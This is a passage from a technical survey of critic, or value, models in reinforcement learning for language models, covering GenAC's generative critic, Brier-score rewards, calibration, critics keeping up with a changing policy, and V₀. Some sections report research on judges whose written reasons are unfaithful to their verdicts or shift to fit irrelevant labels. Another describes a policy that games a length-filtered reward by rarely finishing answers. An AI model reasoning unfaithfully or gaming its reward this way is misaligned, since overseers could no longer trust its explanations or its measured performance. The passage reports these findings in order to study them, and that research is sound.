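The power that reasoning adds depends on its length. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), reasoning adds little if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with input length, and transformers probably still can't solve P-complete problems. If the number of steps grows linearly, reasoning adds more power on sequential problems. Shan and colleagues note that with polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

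### Does the result apply to the current policy?

Feng and Zhong's theorem concerns the optimal value, which is the reward the best possible policy would earn. A critic estimates the reward the current policy will earn, which can be much easier to compute. For example, a policy that always fails has a value of 0 everywhere.

The circuit task largely answers this objection. A fixed-depth transformer can represent the best policy for that task, so the current policy could be the best one. Its value would then equal the optimal value and be just as hard to compute. The theorem therefore covers some policies that a language model could follow, although it cannot show that the policies in real training are among them.

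A language model also samples its tokens at random, so its exact value is an average over a very large number of possible continuations. Computing such averages exactly is probably harder in general than any problem in P. If so, a generative critic could not compute exact values either, though training does not need them.

### Would a rough estimate be easier?

The circuit task remains hard even when rough estimates are allowed. Its values are either 0 or at least 1, so an estimate within 0.4 of the true value is enough to determine the circuit's output. A critic that accurate on every input would solve a P-complete problem.

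Complexity classes describe whether a problem can be solved on every input, including the hardest, but a critic's usefulness depends on its average error over the prefixes that training produces. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that many problems need sequential computation, and they prove that good decisions in some tasks require it. They also acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most of the cases that arise in practice, or come close enough to the right answer to be useful.

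Even the hardest cases become hard only as inputs grow. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their result does not rule out practical transformers solving difficult problems on fairly short inputs. Shan and colleagues infer from the theory that enlarging a scalar critic should help little, because it stays within TC⁰ at any practical size. That inference goes further than the theorem, which does not specify the size at which improvement should stop. For answers of up to 8,192 tokens, a wider or deeper network can represent functions that a smaller one cannot.

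### The policy has already done some of the work

The circuit task is also unusual in rewarding the agent when the circuit outputs 1, whereas language-model training usually rewards a correct answer. When correctness is rewarded, the policy's success can be easy to predict even if the problem is hard. Suppose a prompt asks for the output of a circuit, and the policy reliably works through the gates in order. Its answer is almost always right, so the value is close to 1 for every circuit, and a critic can learn this without evaluating any gates.

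The difficulty returns when the policy skips steps. If it writes only "The output is 1", the value is 1 if the circuit outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, so the critic has to evaluate the circuit itself. Checking is much easier if the policy has written down the output of every gate. Each output depends on at most two inputs, so a shallow circuit can check all the gates at once.

Mathematical answers fall between these extremes, because they show many of their steps but may compress a page of algebra into one line.

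The prefix also tends to contain more of the work as the answer goes on. Feng and Zhong note that in one of their constructions, the values at early steps are hard to compute, while the value at the last step is the immediate reward. A scalar critic limited mainly by unfinished computation should therefore do worst near the start. Kazemnejad and colleagues instead found that PPO's critic became less accurate as the answer progressed. Wang and colleagues' critic for TPPO also made larger errors toward the end of AIME answers. These findings do not support the argument, but they do not refute it either, because a longer prefix contains more steps to check.

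### What 300 tokens of reasoning can add

In Shan and colleagues' experiments, the generative critic writes about 300 tokens before it gives an estimate, with a limit of 1,024. The theory assumes that the reasoning gets longer as the input does, and the paper lists this mismatch among its limitations.

Limiting a generative critic to 1,024 forward passes removes the formal difference between it and a critic that scores in a single pass. With a fixed number of layers, its total depth is also fixed, so it is still within TC⁰. The guarantee for T written steps is also weak at this length. It covers only circuits of up to 300 gates, which would be too small even to read a thousand-token prefix.

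The remaining difference is one of degree. Writing 300 tokens gives the critic 300 sequential passes, each able to use the tokens written before it. That might be enough to redo a line of algebra, test a claimed solution or detect that the policy has dropped a case, but it is usually too few to finish a long answer and check whether it succeeds. The theory makes it plausible that extra passes help, but measuring how much they help on ordinary mathematics problems requires an experiment.

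### Fitting critics to a frozen policy

Shan and colleagues ran such an experiment with a fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, so that the true values did not change during training. The critics started from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and learned from the final rewards of the policy's answers to mathematics problems in the DeepScaleR dataset. The researchers trained each kind of critic ten times at each size, changing only the random seed, for a total of 100 runs.

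The test used one answer to each of 1,024 problems. Cutting the answers at natural breaks gave 14,190 prefixes, about 14 per answer. The policy then wrote 16 continuations from each prefix, and their average reward served as the reference value.

The scalar critics had similar errors at every size, although the largest had more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. Their errors also varied sharply between seeds. The generative critics were more accurate at every size, improved steadily as they grew, and varied much less between seeds.

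The reference values are noisy because each is estimated from only 16 continuations per prefix. The variance of this noise is largest when the true value is 0.5, at 0.25/16, or about 0.0156. The noise is independent of the critic's estimate, so on average it adds the same amount to the measured error of both kinds of critic. In a separate comparison on the same dataset, the mean squared error was 0.0666 for the scalar critic and 0.0531 for the generative one. Subtracting the largest possible noise variance leaves 0.0510 and 0.0375. The difference is still 0.0135, but the generative critic's relative improvement rises from 20% to 26%. Noise therefore cannot explain the gap between the critics or most of the scalar critic's error.

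Both critics are still inaccurate. Taking square roots of the same figures gives a typical error of 0.23 to 0.26 for the scalar critic and 0.19 to 0.23 for the generative critic, while most individual steps change the value by much less than that.

### What the flat curve can and cannot show

As Shan and colleagues expected from the theory, the scalar critics failed to improve with size. Their sensitivity to the seed fits the theory less well, because a limit on what the network can represent is the same for every seed. If some seeds produce a much better critic than others, the network can represent the better values but did not learn them in the other runs, so at least part of the problem must lie in training.

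The choice of training settings may also have flattened the curve. The researchers tried five learning rates and two training lengths for each size of scalar critic. At both 8 and 14 billion parameters, they selected the lowest learning rate and the longer training run, so the best settings for large scalar critics may lie outside the range they searched. The generative critics, however, had no such search and all used the same learning rate. They trained for only 100 steps, while the three largest scalar critics trained for 200.

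In S3AC's pretraining, a larger scalar critic did have a lower error than a smaller one, though it also had more data.

### Several changes at once

Written reasoning is only one of the differences between the two kinds of critic:

| | Scalar critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One number from a new output layer | Text ending in a whole number from 0 to 10, divided by 10 |
| Training signal | Squared error against the final reward | Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the squared error |
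| Positions trained | Every token | One per segment of about 120 tokens |
| Input | Problem and unfinished answer | The same, plus instructions and facts about the policy |
| Warm-up | None | Imitation of reasoning written by GPT-5, in the standard recipe |
| Reasoning before the estimate | None | About 300 tokens |

Any of these could affect accuracy. Keeping the text output, for example, may help the critic use what it learned before reinforcement learning. A larger base model is usually better at mathematics, and a generative critic can apply that ability by producing text, as it was already trained to do. A scalar critic has to learn from final rewards how to turn its internal state into a probability. This could explain why only the generative critics improved with size, even if both kinds could represent the same values.

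Shan and colleagues tested two of the other differences, the warm-up and the facts about the policy, by removing each separately from a generative critic with 8 billion parameters. The critic's error rose from 0.051 to 0.056 without the warm-up and to 0.058 without the facts about the policy. Both errors were still lower than the scalar critic's 0.0666.

Removing both might come close, however. If the two effects were additive, the error would be about 0.063, and only a small gap would be left to attribute to the output, the training signal and the reasoning. This estimate is rough because the effects may overlap and the full critic's error was 0.051 in one comparison and 0.0531 in another.

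Giving the critic the policy's size and average success rate helped in this test, which is also odd. These facts hardly change while the policy is frozen, so the critic could have learned them from the rewards. They may help by guiding the critic's reasoning rather than by supplying information.

A critic that reasons still needs suitable training. When Shan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same prompt and facts, its error was 0.129, about twice that of the trained scalar critic. GPT-5 had not learned from this policy's successes and failures.

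The experiments do not include a critic that has the same prompt, text output and training reward as the generative one but writes its score, a number from 0 to 10, as its first token. Without that comparison, they cannot show how much of the 20% reduction in error comes from the reasoning and how much from the other changes.

### Could better training close the gap?

The main rival explanation is that a single pass can represent useful values, but the usual training fails to find them. *Start Classifying*, which trained critics to predict probabilities over bins, takes this view.

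One of its suggestions concerns the gradient that reaches the network's final internal state h. In a scalar critic, this gradient is always a multiple of the output weights w, so every training example pushes h along the same line, forward or backward. A critic with many outputs has a separate set of weights for each. If p holds its predicted probabilities, q the target probabilities and W all the weights, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

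Wᵀ(p − q)

This can point in many directions, depending on which outputs are too high or too low. The restriction applies to one example at one moment. Over many updates, w changes and the layers below can change in many ways.

A generative critic also has many outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary, so it may share this advantage whether or not it reasons. Having more outputs is not enough, because the binned critic did worse than ordinary PPO when its target was a single bin. The paper attributes part of the benefit to spreading the target over neighbouring bins, which discourages extreme predictions, and presents both explanations as plausible but unproven.

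With SP³O, Li and colleagues also reduced a single-pass critic's error just by training it at fewer positions, so the ordinary critic in that experiment had not reached the limit of what one pass can represent. A network's internal state contains useful information about success even before any critic reasons about it. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), the policy's internal states helped predict its success rates on new prompts.

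Better training has not removed the weakness, though. In the fixed-policy test, TPPO's redesigned critic predicted the direction of a change in value only slightly better than chance. This could reflect a limit on what a single forward pass can compute, but it could equally mean that the best training method has not been found yet.

Researchers could test the two explanations by varying only the length of the critic's reasoning. If sequential computation is the main constraint, accuracy should improve as the reasoning limit rises from zero to several hundred tokens, especially on prefixes where the policy has skipped steps. If the output format and training signal matter more, a critic that writes its score immediately should be nearly as accurate with a small fraction of the compute.

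## How a critic that reasons before scoring is built and trained

Researchers taught language models to grade finished answers in writing before they tried the same with unfinished ones. They often use a reward model to score many sampled answers to a problem, then keep the one with the highest score. The reward model usually outputs only a number. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead asked a language model whether the answer was correct and used the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. In a second version, the model writes out a check of each step before answering.

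The written check can catch errors that a scalar model misses. In one grade-school problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. A wrong solution gave the price of the pair as $8 instead of $16. The scalar model scored this solution 0.999, while the model that wrote a check found the error and scored the solution 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues usually averaged the scores from 32 sampled checks, because a single check can contain mistakes. Choosing answers by their average score raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

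*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reasons before scoring each step of a solution. The model analyses the step in words, writes a short Python program to test it, reads the program's output and then outputs Yes or No. With 7 billion parameters and several sampled checks per step, it was better than a 72-billion-parameter scalar model at finding errors in mathematical solutions.

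Reasoning before scoring does not guarantee a better score. In *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which of two answers people prefer. Some models reasoned first and were trained with GRPO on whether their verdict matched the human choice. These did much worse than a plain scalar model. The team's own method, which adds written reasoning but keeps the scalar model's training objective, beat both. They read the score from the probability of "Yes", because asking for a written rating imposes a strict format and makes the task harder.

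### How a value differs from a grade

The value of an unfinished answer depends on who will continue it, unlike the grade of a finished answer, which is the same no matter who wrote it. For example, to label GenPRM's training data, Zhao and colleagues had a model complete each partial solution 32 to 128 times and counted how often it reached the right answer. The model often failed on hard problems even after a correct step, and it still succeeded part of the time after some incorrect steps.

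Both cases give misleading labels to a model meant to judge whether a step is correct. Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by dividing the success rate after a step by the rate before it and counting the step as good if the ratio was at least 0.8. For a value critic, neither case is an error, as long as the policy itself writes the completions.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) divides a critic's task into identifying what earns a high reward and predicting what the policy will do next. *CALIBER* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that state confidence in their own answers. Before the model reasons, its stated confidence should match its ability to solve the question, and afterwards it should match the chance that this particular answer is right. A critic's estimate likewise shifts from forecasting the policy's ability to judging the answer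 as the response nears its end.

### Earlier critics that wrote comments

*Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) represents the value as text. A language model reads several sampled continuations and summarizes them in a written evaluation, the verbal counterpart of a Monte Carlo value. In a bootstrapped version, the model combines the next step with an existing evaluation of what follows.

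Reading many continuations becomes impractical when tasks are long. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the critic to predict a short summary of how the task will go, including the final reward. The training target combines the actual next step with the critic's own summary of the rest. The model uses these predictions to write a critique of the policy's action. The policy revises the action in response, then trains to produce the revised version directly, so the update uses no numerical advantage.

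On the retail part of τ-bench, a test of customer service with tools, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.42 with this method and 0.31 with PPO. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.56 with this method and 0.52 with PPO. On hard mathematics problems, where the whole answer counts as one action, the larger model did slightly worse with this method (72.7%) than with PPO (73.4%).

Hong and colleagues also tested how much the critiques reveal about the value. They had a separate model turn each critique into a probability of success and measured explained variance on 100 new attempts at each kind of task:

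| Critic | Retail tasks | Airline tasks (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Language critic before training | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Language critic after training | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Scalar critic | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The scalar critic estimated value more accurately, though it had trained on exactly this objective and the language critic had not. A model can therefore write helpful comments on an action without being the most accurate at estimating its value.

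Some language critics work only after the attempt is over. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one, CriticSearch, which reads the whole attempt and the reference answer before it grades each search. Its grades cannot serve as a baseline in the usual way, because they depend on the actions being graded and a baseline must be independent of them.

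### From a written score to an advantage

Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), the method of Shan and colleagues, keeps the ordinary numerical value and changes how the critic arrives at it. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each of 128 problems, and a program gives each answer a reward R of 0 or 1.
2. A simple rule cuts each answer into segments at full stops and line breaks, except those inside mathematical expressions. It then merges short pieces until each segment has at least 64 tokens. The average is about 120, so a 4,000-token answer has about 33 segments.
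3. The critic receives the problem and a prefix that ends at a segment boundary. It writes its reasoning and then an integer from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10 to get the value v.
4. Every token in the segment that follows the prefix takes v as its baseline. At λ = 1, the advantage of each token is R − v.
5. PPO updates the policy with these advantages after rescaling them across the batch. The critic then trains on the same outcomes.

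The critic's prompt briefly describes the policy and gives five instructions: assess the problem's difficulty; infer the policy's ability from what it has written; look for progress, errors or confusion; consider the chance of success; and give the score. Shan and colleagues chose whole-number scores because they expected a language model to handle them more naturally than arbitrary decimals.

GenAC estimates the value of the bare prompt from the eight answers to the same problem instead of using the critic. The method therefore still relies on a group of answers for its first baseline.

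One value can validly serve as the baseline for a whole segment, because a token's baseline may be any function of the text before that token. But the baseline goes out of date within the segment. If the policy makes a fatal error in the first ten tokens of a 120-token segment, the other 110 still have the baseline computed before the error.

This arrangement also suits λ = 1 better than lower values. The value estimate is constant within a segment, so the change δₜ is zero except at the segment's last token. With λ = 0, that token, often a full stop or a line break, would receive all the credit for the segment. A version of GenAC that bootstrapped would have to compute the change in value for each segment and then assign it to every token in that segment.

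Because the critic samples its reasoning, it may give the same prefix different scores. This adds noise to the policy's update but no bias at λ = 1, because the critic's random choices do not depend on what the policy writes next. If the true value is 0.6 and the scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average squared advantage rises from 0.24 to 0.28. Averaging several scores, as Zhang and colleagues did, would remove most of this increase, but GenAC samples only one score per prefix to save compute.

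### Why the critic's reward favours honest probabilities

The critic learns from the same final rewards as a scalar critic, but through reinforcement learning. Its own reward for stating v is

1 − (R − v)²

or 0 if the program cannot find a valid score in the text. Let p be the policy's true probability of success from the prefix. With probability p the answer succeeds and the critic gets 1 − (1 − v)². Otherwise it gets 1 − v². The expected reward is therefore

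p [1 − (1 − v)²] + (1 − p)(1 − v²) = 1 − p + 2pv − v² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (v − p)²

Only the last term depends on v. It is zero when v = p and negative otherwise, so the critic's average reward is highest when it outputs the true probability.

For p = 0.3, four possible scores give these rewards:

| Score | Reward if the answer succeeds | Reward if it fails | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
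| 3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

The error must be squared in the reward. If the reward were 1 − |R − v|, the critic would learn to write 0 whenever failure was more likely than success and 10 whenever success was more likely. At p = 0.3, for example, the expected reward would be 0.7 − 0.4v, which is highest at v = 0.

Statisticians call the squared error of a stated probability the Brier score. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) uses it to train policies and notes that the optimum is the true distribution, not the most likely outcome. *RL-ARC* (2026) includes it in the reward for models that state their confidence in their own answers.

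The formula also covers a critic whose score varies from sample to sample. If its scores for a prefix have mean m and variance s², the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (m − p)² − s²

Training therefore discourages inconsistent scores as well as biased ones.

The right score earns the highest reward only on average, and by a small margin. At p = 0.3, a critic that writes 4 instead of 3 loses 0.01 in expected reward, while the reward for writing 3 differs by 0.40 between a success and a failure. A scalar critic learns more from each outcome, because the gradient of its squared error gives the direction in which to change the estimate. GenAC uses REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which only makes the sampled text more likely in proportion to its reward. The published pseudocode does not subtract a baseline from this reward, so the critic's updates are noisier than the policy's.

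GenAC makes up for the noise by training its critic on many samples. Late in training, each critic update uses about 8,400 scored pieces of reasoning, from 256 answers with 33 segments each.

### What the eleven-point scale costs

With scores in steps of 0.1, even a perfect critic can be off by up to 0.05. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rounding error is spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, and its mean square is

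0.1²/12 ≈ 0.00083

This is less than 2% of the trained critic's mean squared error of 0.051, so a finer scale would hardly improve the estimates at present.

Rounding matters more for small changes in value. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.56 to 0.64 leaves the score at 6, while a step from 0.64 to 0.66 moves it from 6 to 7. If we again assume that values are evenly spread, and that the two rounding errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a typical error of about 0.04. At λ = 1, GenAC does not use differences between scores as advantages. If it did, this error would be a real limitation, because most reasoning steps change the value by very little.

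### Warm-up, pretraining and joint training

The critic goes through three stages of training. In the first, it imitates reasoning written by GPT-5. Shan and colleagues took one random prefix from an answer to each of 12,800 problems, gave GPT-5 the critic's prompt and used its replies without filtering them. In earlier work, Zhang and colleagues showed a reference solution to the model that wrote their checks, then discarded any check with the wrong verdict. GenAC doesn't need either step because GPT-5 is a poor judge of this policy anyway, and the imitation stage only has to teach the critic the format and length of its reasoning.

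The second stage corrects the critic's scores. The policy stays frozen while the critic trains for 100 steps on the actual outcomes of the policy's answers, using the squared-error reward and the same 12,800 problems. In the third stage, the policy and the critic take turns training for 200 steps on 25,600 problems. The critic makes its estimates for each batch before it trains on that batch's outcomes. If it trained first, it could memorize how a particular answer ended, and its estimate would no longer be a valid baseline for that answer.

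Shan and colleagues measured the mean squared error after the first two stages, with the policy described in the prompt throughout:

| Critic | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base without training | 0.299 |
| After the warm-up | 0.137 |
| After the warm-up and reinforcement learning | 0.051 |
| After reinforcement learning alone | 0.056 |

The untrained model did worse than a critic that always writes 5. That critic is never off by more than 0.5, so its mean squared error is at most 0.25.

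The warm-up lowers the final error only slightly. With both stages, the error falls by 0.162 during the warm-up and by another 0.086 during reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning alone (the last row of the table) lowers it by 0.243, which is 0.005 less than the two stages together. The warm-up more clearly helps keep the length of the critic's reasoning steady. Without it, the reasoning started out longer and its length fluctuated widely during training. Length matters because the critic writes new reasoning for every segment.

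Feng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on verdicts alone produced poor judges of human preference. GenAC's critic, however, learns well from outcomes alone, even without examples to imitate. The tasks differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that GenAC's reward depends on the probability the critic states, while a reward for the right verdict is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded judgement.

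### A discarded solution in a tangent problem

Shan and colleagues illustrate the trained critic with a problem that asks for the x-coordinate at which two curves have parallel tangents. Tangents are parallel where the curves have the same slope, so the solver has to set the two derivatives equal and solve for x. For y = x² + 1 and y = x³, for example, the equation is 2x = 3x², and both x = 0 and x = 2/3 are valid.

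In one example, the policy began correctly, and the critic estimated its chance of success at 0.6. In the fourth step, the policy dismissed a valid solution because of a conceptual mistake. While reasoning, the critic identified the mistake and lowered its estimate to 0.1. The scalar critic's estimates for the same answer were less informative and partly misleading.

The critic scores each prefix separately and does not see its earlier scores. Its scores therefore drop sharply at an error only if the estimates before and after the error are both good. A scalar critic computes neighbouring estimates from almost identical internal states, which tends to keep them close, but nothing in this critic's design does so.

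*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the opposite behaviour in an ordinary PPO critic. The critic's estimates rose when the policy verified a conclusion or adopted a promising approach, but did not fall at the error that later led to a contradiction. Both papers rely on a few chosen examples here, which show that each behaviour can occur but not how often.

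Because GenAC uses λ = 1, the drop from 0.6 to 0.1 does not single out the faulty step within this one answer. If the answer fails, the tokens in that step receive −0.6 (before rescaling), as would the tokens in a correct step with the same starting estimate. The lower estimate mainly reduces the penalty on the tokens in the next segment, which receive −0.1.

### Does the score follow from the written reasoning?

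The training does not require the critic's text to explain its score, even though the text reads like an explanation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful to the degree that the written steps match the computation that produced the answer. GenAC's reward depends only on the final score. REINFORCE applies that reward to every token, so it makes reasoning that comes before accurate scores more likely, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

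Research on similar models suggests that the text often influences the result. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that, in a judge that writes its reasons first, the verdict only repeated a decision already in the text. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most judges became less consistent when they answered without reasoning, although a few of the strongest models held steady or improved slightly on hard comparisons.

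*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence, which cut its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166 while its accuracy barely changed. Measurements of the network's internal state suggested that information about whether an answer was correct was already present before this training, and that training mainly improved how well the model converted it into a stated number.

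The final score can also contradict the reasoning. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) examined responses that mention a confidence level in the reasoning and then give a final score. The two differed by more than 20 points in 0.5% of cases in the original model, and in 28.0% after training with a Brier loss on the score token alone. In a typical mismatch, the reasoning ended at about 60% and the final score was 20. GenAC also trains the reasoning tokens, which may make such contradictions less likely, but its reward does not penalize them.

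Rewarding only the outcome can make the reasoning worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges to choose between two answers and compared their reasons with those of human experts. After training on the verdict alone, the judges recovered 21% of the experts' reasons, down from 25%. They praised one answer without comparing it to the other in 62% of their reasons, up from 18%. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the verdicts contradicted them. A reward that required both good reasons and a correct verdict raised the share of experts' reasons recovered to 37% and made the verdicts more accurate.

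Training a judge on verdicts alone does not always make its reasons less sound. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured how often a correct verdict came with unsound reasons, using reference reasons from Gemini 3 Pro. On one benchmark, this training raised the share from 40.0% to 46.9% for a 14-billion-parameter judge but left it nearly unchanged for an 8-billion-parameter one (45.8% before and 44.6% after).

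Irrelevant information can also change a judge's verdict and explanation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) changed the labels on pairs of summaries but not the summaries, and the judges' rankings and explanations shifted to fit the labels. The effect was much smaller when the judge had to write down its evidence before scoring and could not then edit it. GenAC's critic also writes before it scores, but nothing checks whether its evidence is real.

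Researchers can test whether a model depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and then checking whether the answer changes (*Lie to Me*, 2026). *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation of 12 open models in which measured faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Shan and colleagues did not test whether their critic depends on its written reasoning, so its explanation of the tangent error is plausible but unconfirmed.

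Unfaithful reasoning is less dangerous in a critic than in a reward model when training the policy. Lai and colleagues compared two judges whose verdicts were about equally accurate, using each to supply the reward for training a policy. The policy kept improving with one judge but deteriorated with the other, whose reasons were more often unsound. In GenAC, a program supplies the reward and the critic supplies only a baseline. At λ = 1, a score based on bad reasons makes the updates noisier, but the policy gains nothing by writing text that the critic overrates.

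## Keeping the critic accurate while the policy changes

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that a reward model can stay fixed during training, but a critic has to be updated along with the policy. The value of the same prefix changes as the policy learns.

Suppose a prefix leaves three steps to do, and the policy gets each step right 80% of the time. The value of the prefix is 0.8³, or about 0.51. If more training raises the policy's accuracy to 90% per step, the value rises to 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the old estimate of 0.51 is now about 0.22 too low.

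With λ = 1, an outdated estimate only adds noise, raising the average squared advantage from 0.198 to 0.245 in the example. With λ = 0, it can push the policy in the wrong direction. If a policy checks its answers badly at first and later learns to check them well, a critic with outdated estimates will keep undervaluing checking.

### Refitting the critic on every batch

The usual remedy is joint training, in which the critic trains on the rewards from each new batch. The critic's estimates still always lag slightly behind the policy. If the value of a prefix rises by 0.002 per update and each round of critic training closes 10% of the gap, the estimate ends up about 0.02 too low. If each round closes only 2%, it ends up about 0.1 too low. A critic that learns faster lags less, but it also reacts more to chance outcomes in the latest batch.

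Developers therefore often give the critic a higher learning rate than the policy. *T1* uses a rate 15 times as high, on the grounds that fitting a known target tolerates larger steps than improving a policy. In its exploratory runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, increasing the ratio of the two rates from 10 to 20 raised the critic's explained variance from −39 to 0.11.

The critic also has to train on all the answers the policy produces. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) examines the common practice of discarding answers that hit the length limit. Suppose half of a policy's answers hit the limit and receive no reward, while 80% of the finished ones succeed. The true value is 0.4, but a critic trained only on finished answers learns 0.8. If the policy's update also leaves out unfinished answers, training maximizes the success rate among finished answers and does not penalize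 the policy for failing to finish. In a programming experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model, the average reward of finished answers rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%.

EasyPPO leaves unfinished answers out of the policy's update but still trains the critic on them. In the example, this gives finished answers a baseline of 0.4 and an average advantage of +0.4, which encourages the policy to finish. EasyPPO also trains the critic on smaller batches and gives less weight to prompts whose rewards vary widely, because their noise would otherwise dominate the critic's updates. Its best scores were higher than PPO's by a relative 14.9% on programming, 2.3% on mathematics and 9.5% on search tasks. Each comparison used only one run per method.

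Few papers check directly whether joint training keeps the critic accurate as the policy changes. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* checks every 40 steps by sampling eight new answers to each validation prompt and comparing their average reward with the estimate. Both the average error and the correlation stayed stable as the policy improved. However, that estimator has an advantage over a separate critic because it uses the policy's own internal states, which change along with the policy.

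A critic's ranking of answers may be more stable than the values it assigns them. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used nine versions of a critic from one PPO run to score answers from ten versions of the policy. The share of pairs in which a right answer scored higher than a wrong one to the same problem rose from 76.5% for the earliest critic to 84.2%. However, the best cutoff score for separating right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.46 to 1.08 across the nine critics, and a score above 1 cannot be a probability. The test used finished answers, which are right or wrong no matter which policy wrote them, so it gives little evidence of how quickly estimates for unfinished answers go out of date.

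### Describing the policy in the critic's prompt

A scalar critic has to store all its information about the policy in its weights, but a generative critic can also get information about the policy from its prompt. Shan and colleagues call this in-context conditioning. GenAC's prompt begins with the policy's size (8 billion parameters) and its average success rate on the dataset (0.29 in the published example).

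The size never changes during a run, so only the success rate can tell the critic that the policy has improved. After each new answer with reward r, the program updates the average r̄:

r̄ ← c · r̄ + (1 − c) · r

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older answers lose weight in the average. The latest answer has weight 1 − c, the one before it c(1 − c), and so on, so the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − c) answers. The paper doesn't give a value for c. At c = 0.999, the average would cover about 1,000 answers, close to one GenAC batch of 1,024.

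The published pseudocode starts the average at 0. With c = 0.999 and a true success rate of 0.29, the critic's estimate would be 0.19 after the first batch and 0.25 after the second. The average also includes the rewards of the answers being evaluated, although a baseline should not depend on them. The effect is small, because with this c one reward can move the average by at most 0.001.

A single average success rate doesn't show where the policy improved. If the rate rises from 0.29 to 0.45 because the policy has become better at algebra, the higher average in the critic's prompt suggests the same improvement in geometry. The critic has to rely on the unfinished answer and its own training to tell the two apart. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* gives its critic more specific evidence by including other answers to the same problem and their rewards. These examples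 show both what earns a reward and how the current policy reasons about that problem.

### An ablation on a policy that never changed

Shan and colleagues removed the policy's description from the prompt to measure what it contributes. The table gives each critic's mean squared error against Monte Carlo values.

| Critic | Without the description | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, not trained as a critic | 0.164 | 0.129 |
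| Qwen3-8B-Base, not trained as a critic | 0.308 | 0.299 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after the warm-up | 0.164 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after the warm-up and reinforcement learning | 0.058 | 0.051 |

The description helped in every case. It cut GPT-5's error by 21% and the fully trained critic's by 12%. Even with the description, GPT-5's typical error was 0.36, although GPT-5 is a much stronger model than the policy. The description closed only about a third of the gap between GPT-5 alone and the best critic, so giving a critic two facts about a policy doesn't replace training it on that policy's successes and failures.

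All these figures come from the frozen initial policy, whose success rate hardly changed. They show that the description helps when the critic scores the policy it was pretrained on, but not that the critic adjusts its estimates by the right amount when the success rate rises. The critic had little chance to learn this adjustment during pretraining, because every prompt gave nearly the same success rate.

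Shan and colleagues say that in-context conditioning keeps the critic calibrated throughout training, but they do not report the critic's error at any point in joint training, or a joint run without the description. Their evidence for later stages is indirect. The policy kept improving, and the critic did well on unfamiliar datasets, but that tests the critic on new problems rather than on a changed policy.

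A direct test could sample 16 continuations from each of 100 prefixes every 40 updates, which would add less than 4% to the number of answers GenAC samples. Running the critic on those prefixes with the current success rate, with the original one and with none would show whether the description helps the critic stay accurate as the policy changes.

### Estimating success from a policy's record

*V₀* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed description of the policy, a record of which of 256 other problems the policy solved. From this record, the model estimates any policy's chance of solving a given problem. In tests on changing policies, the program supplied a newer record when the policy improved and left V₀'s weights unchanged. V₀ makes its estimate before the answer starts (the zero stands for this first state), so it cannot assign credit within an answer.

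V₀ treats the record as a table. A frozen language model turns each problem into an embedding, which a small trained network reduces to a row of features. TabPFN, a network designed to predict missing table entries, then takes the 256 rows with known results as input and predicts the result for the new problem in one forward pass.

Training such a model has a pitfall. A strong policy solves most problems and a weak one fails most, so V₀ could reduce its error by reading only the average success rate in the record and ignoring the new problem. Zhang and colleagues counter this with an additional loss on pairs of problems that share a record, where the policy solved one and failed the other:

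−log σ(score of the solved problem − score of the failed problem)

This loss uses the difference between the two problems' scores, so anything the record adds equally to both cancels out, and V₀ can reduce the loss only by telling the problems apart. GenAC's critic might be able to rely on the average instead of telling problems apart, since its prompt states that average.

To test V₀, Zhang and colleagues trained three policies with GRPO and saved about 247 versions of each. They compared V₀ with a scalar critic that kept training as each policy changed. They measured mean squared error and tracking accuracy, which is how often the value model correctly identified which of two versions of a policy solved a given problem more often.

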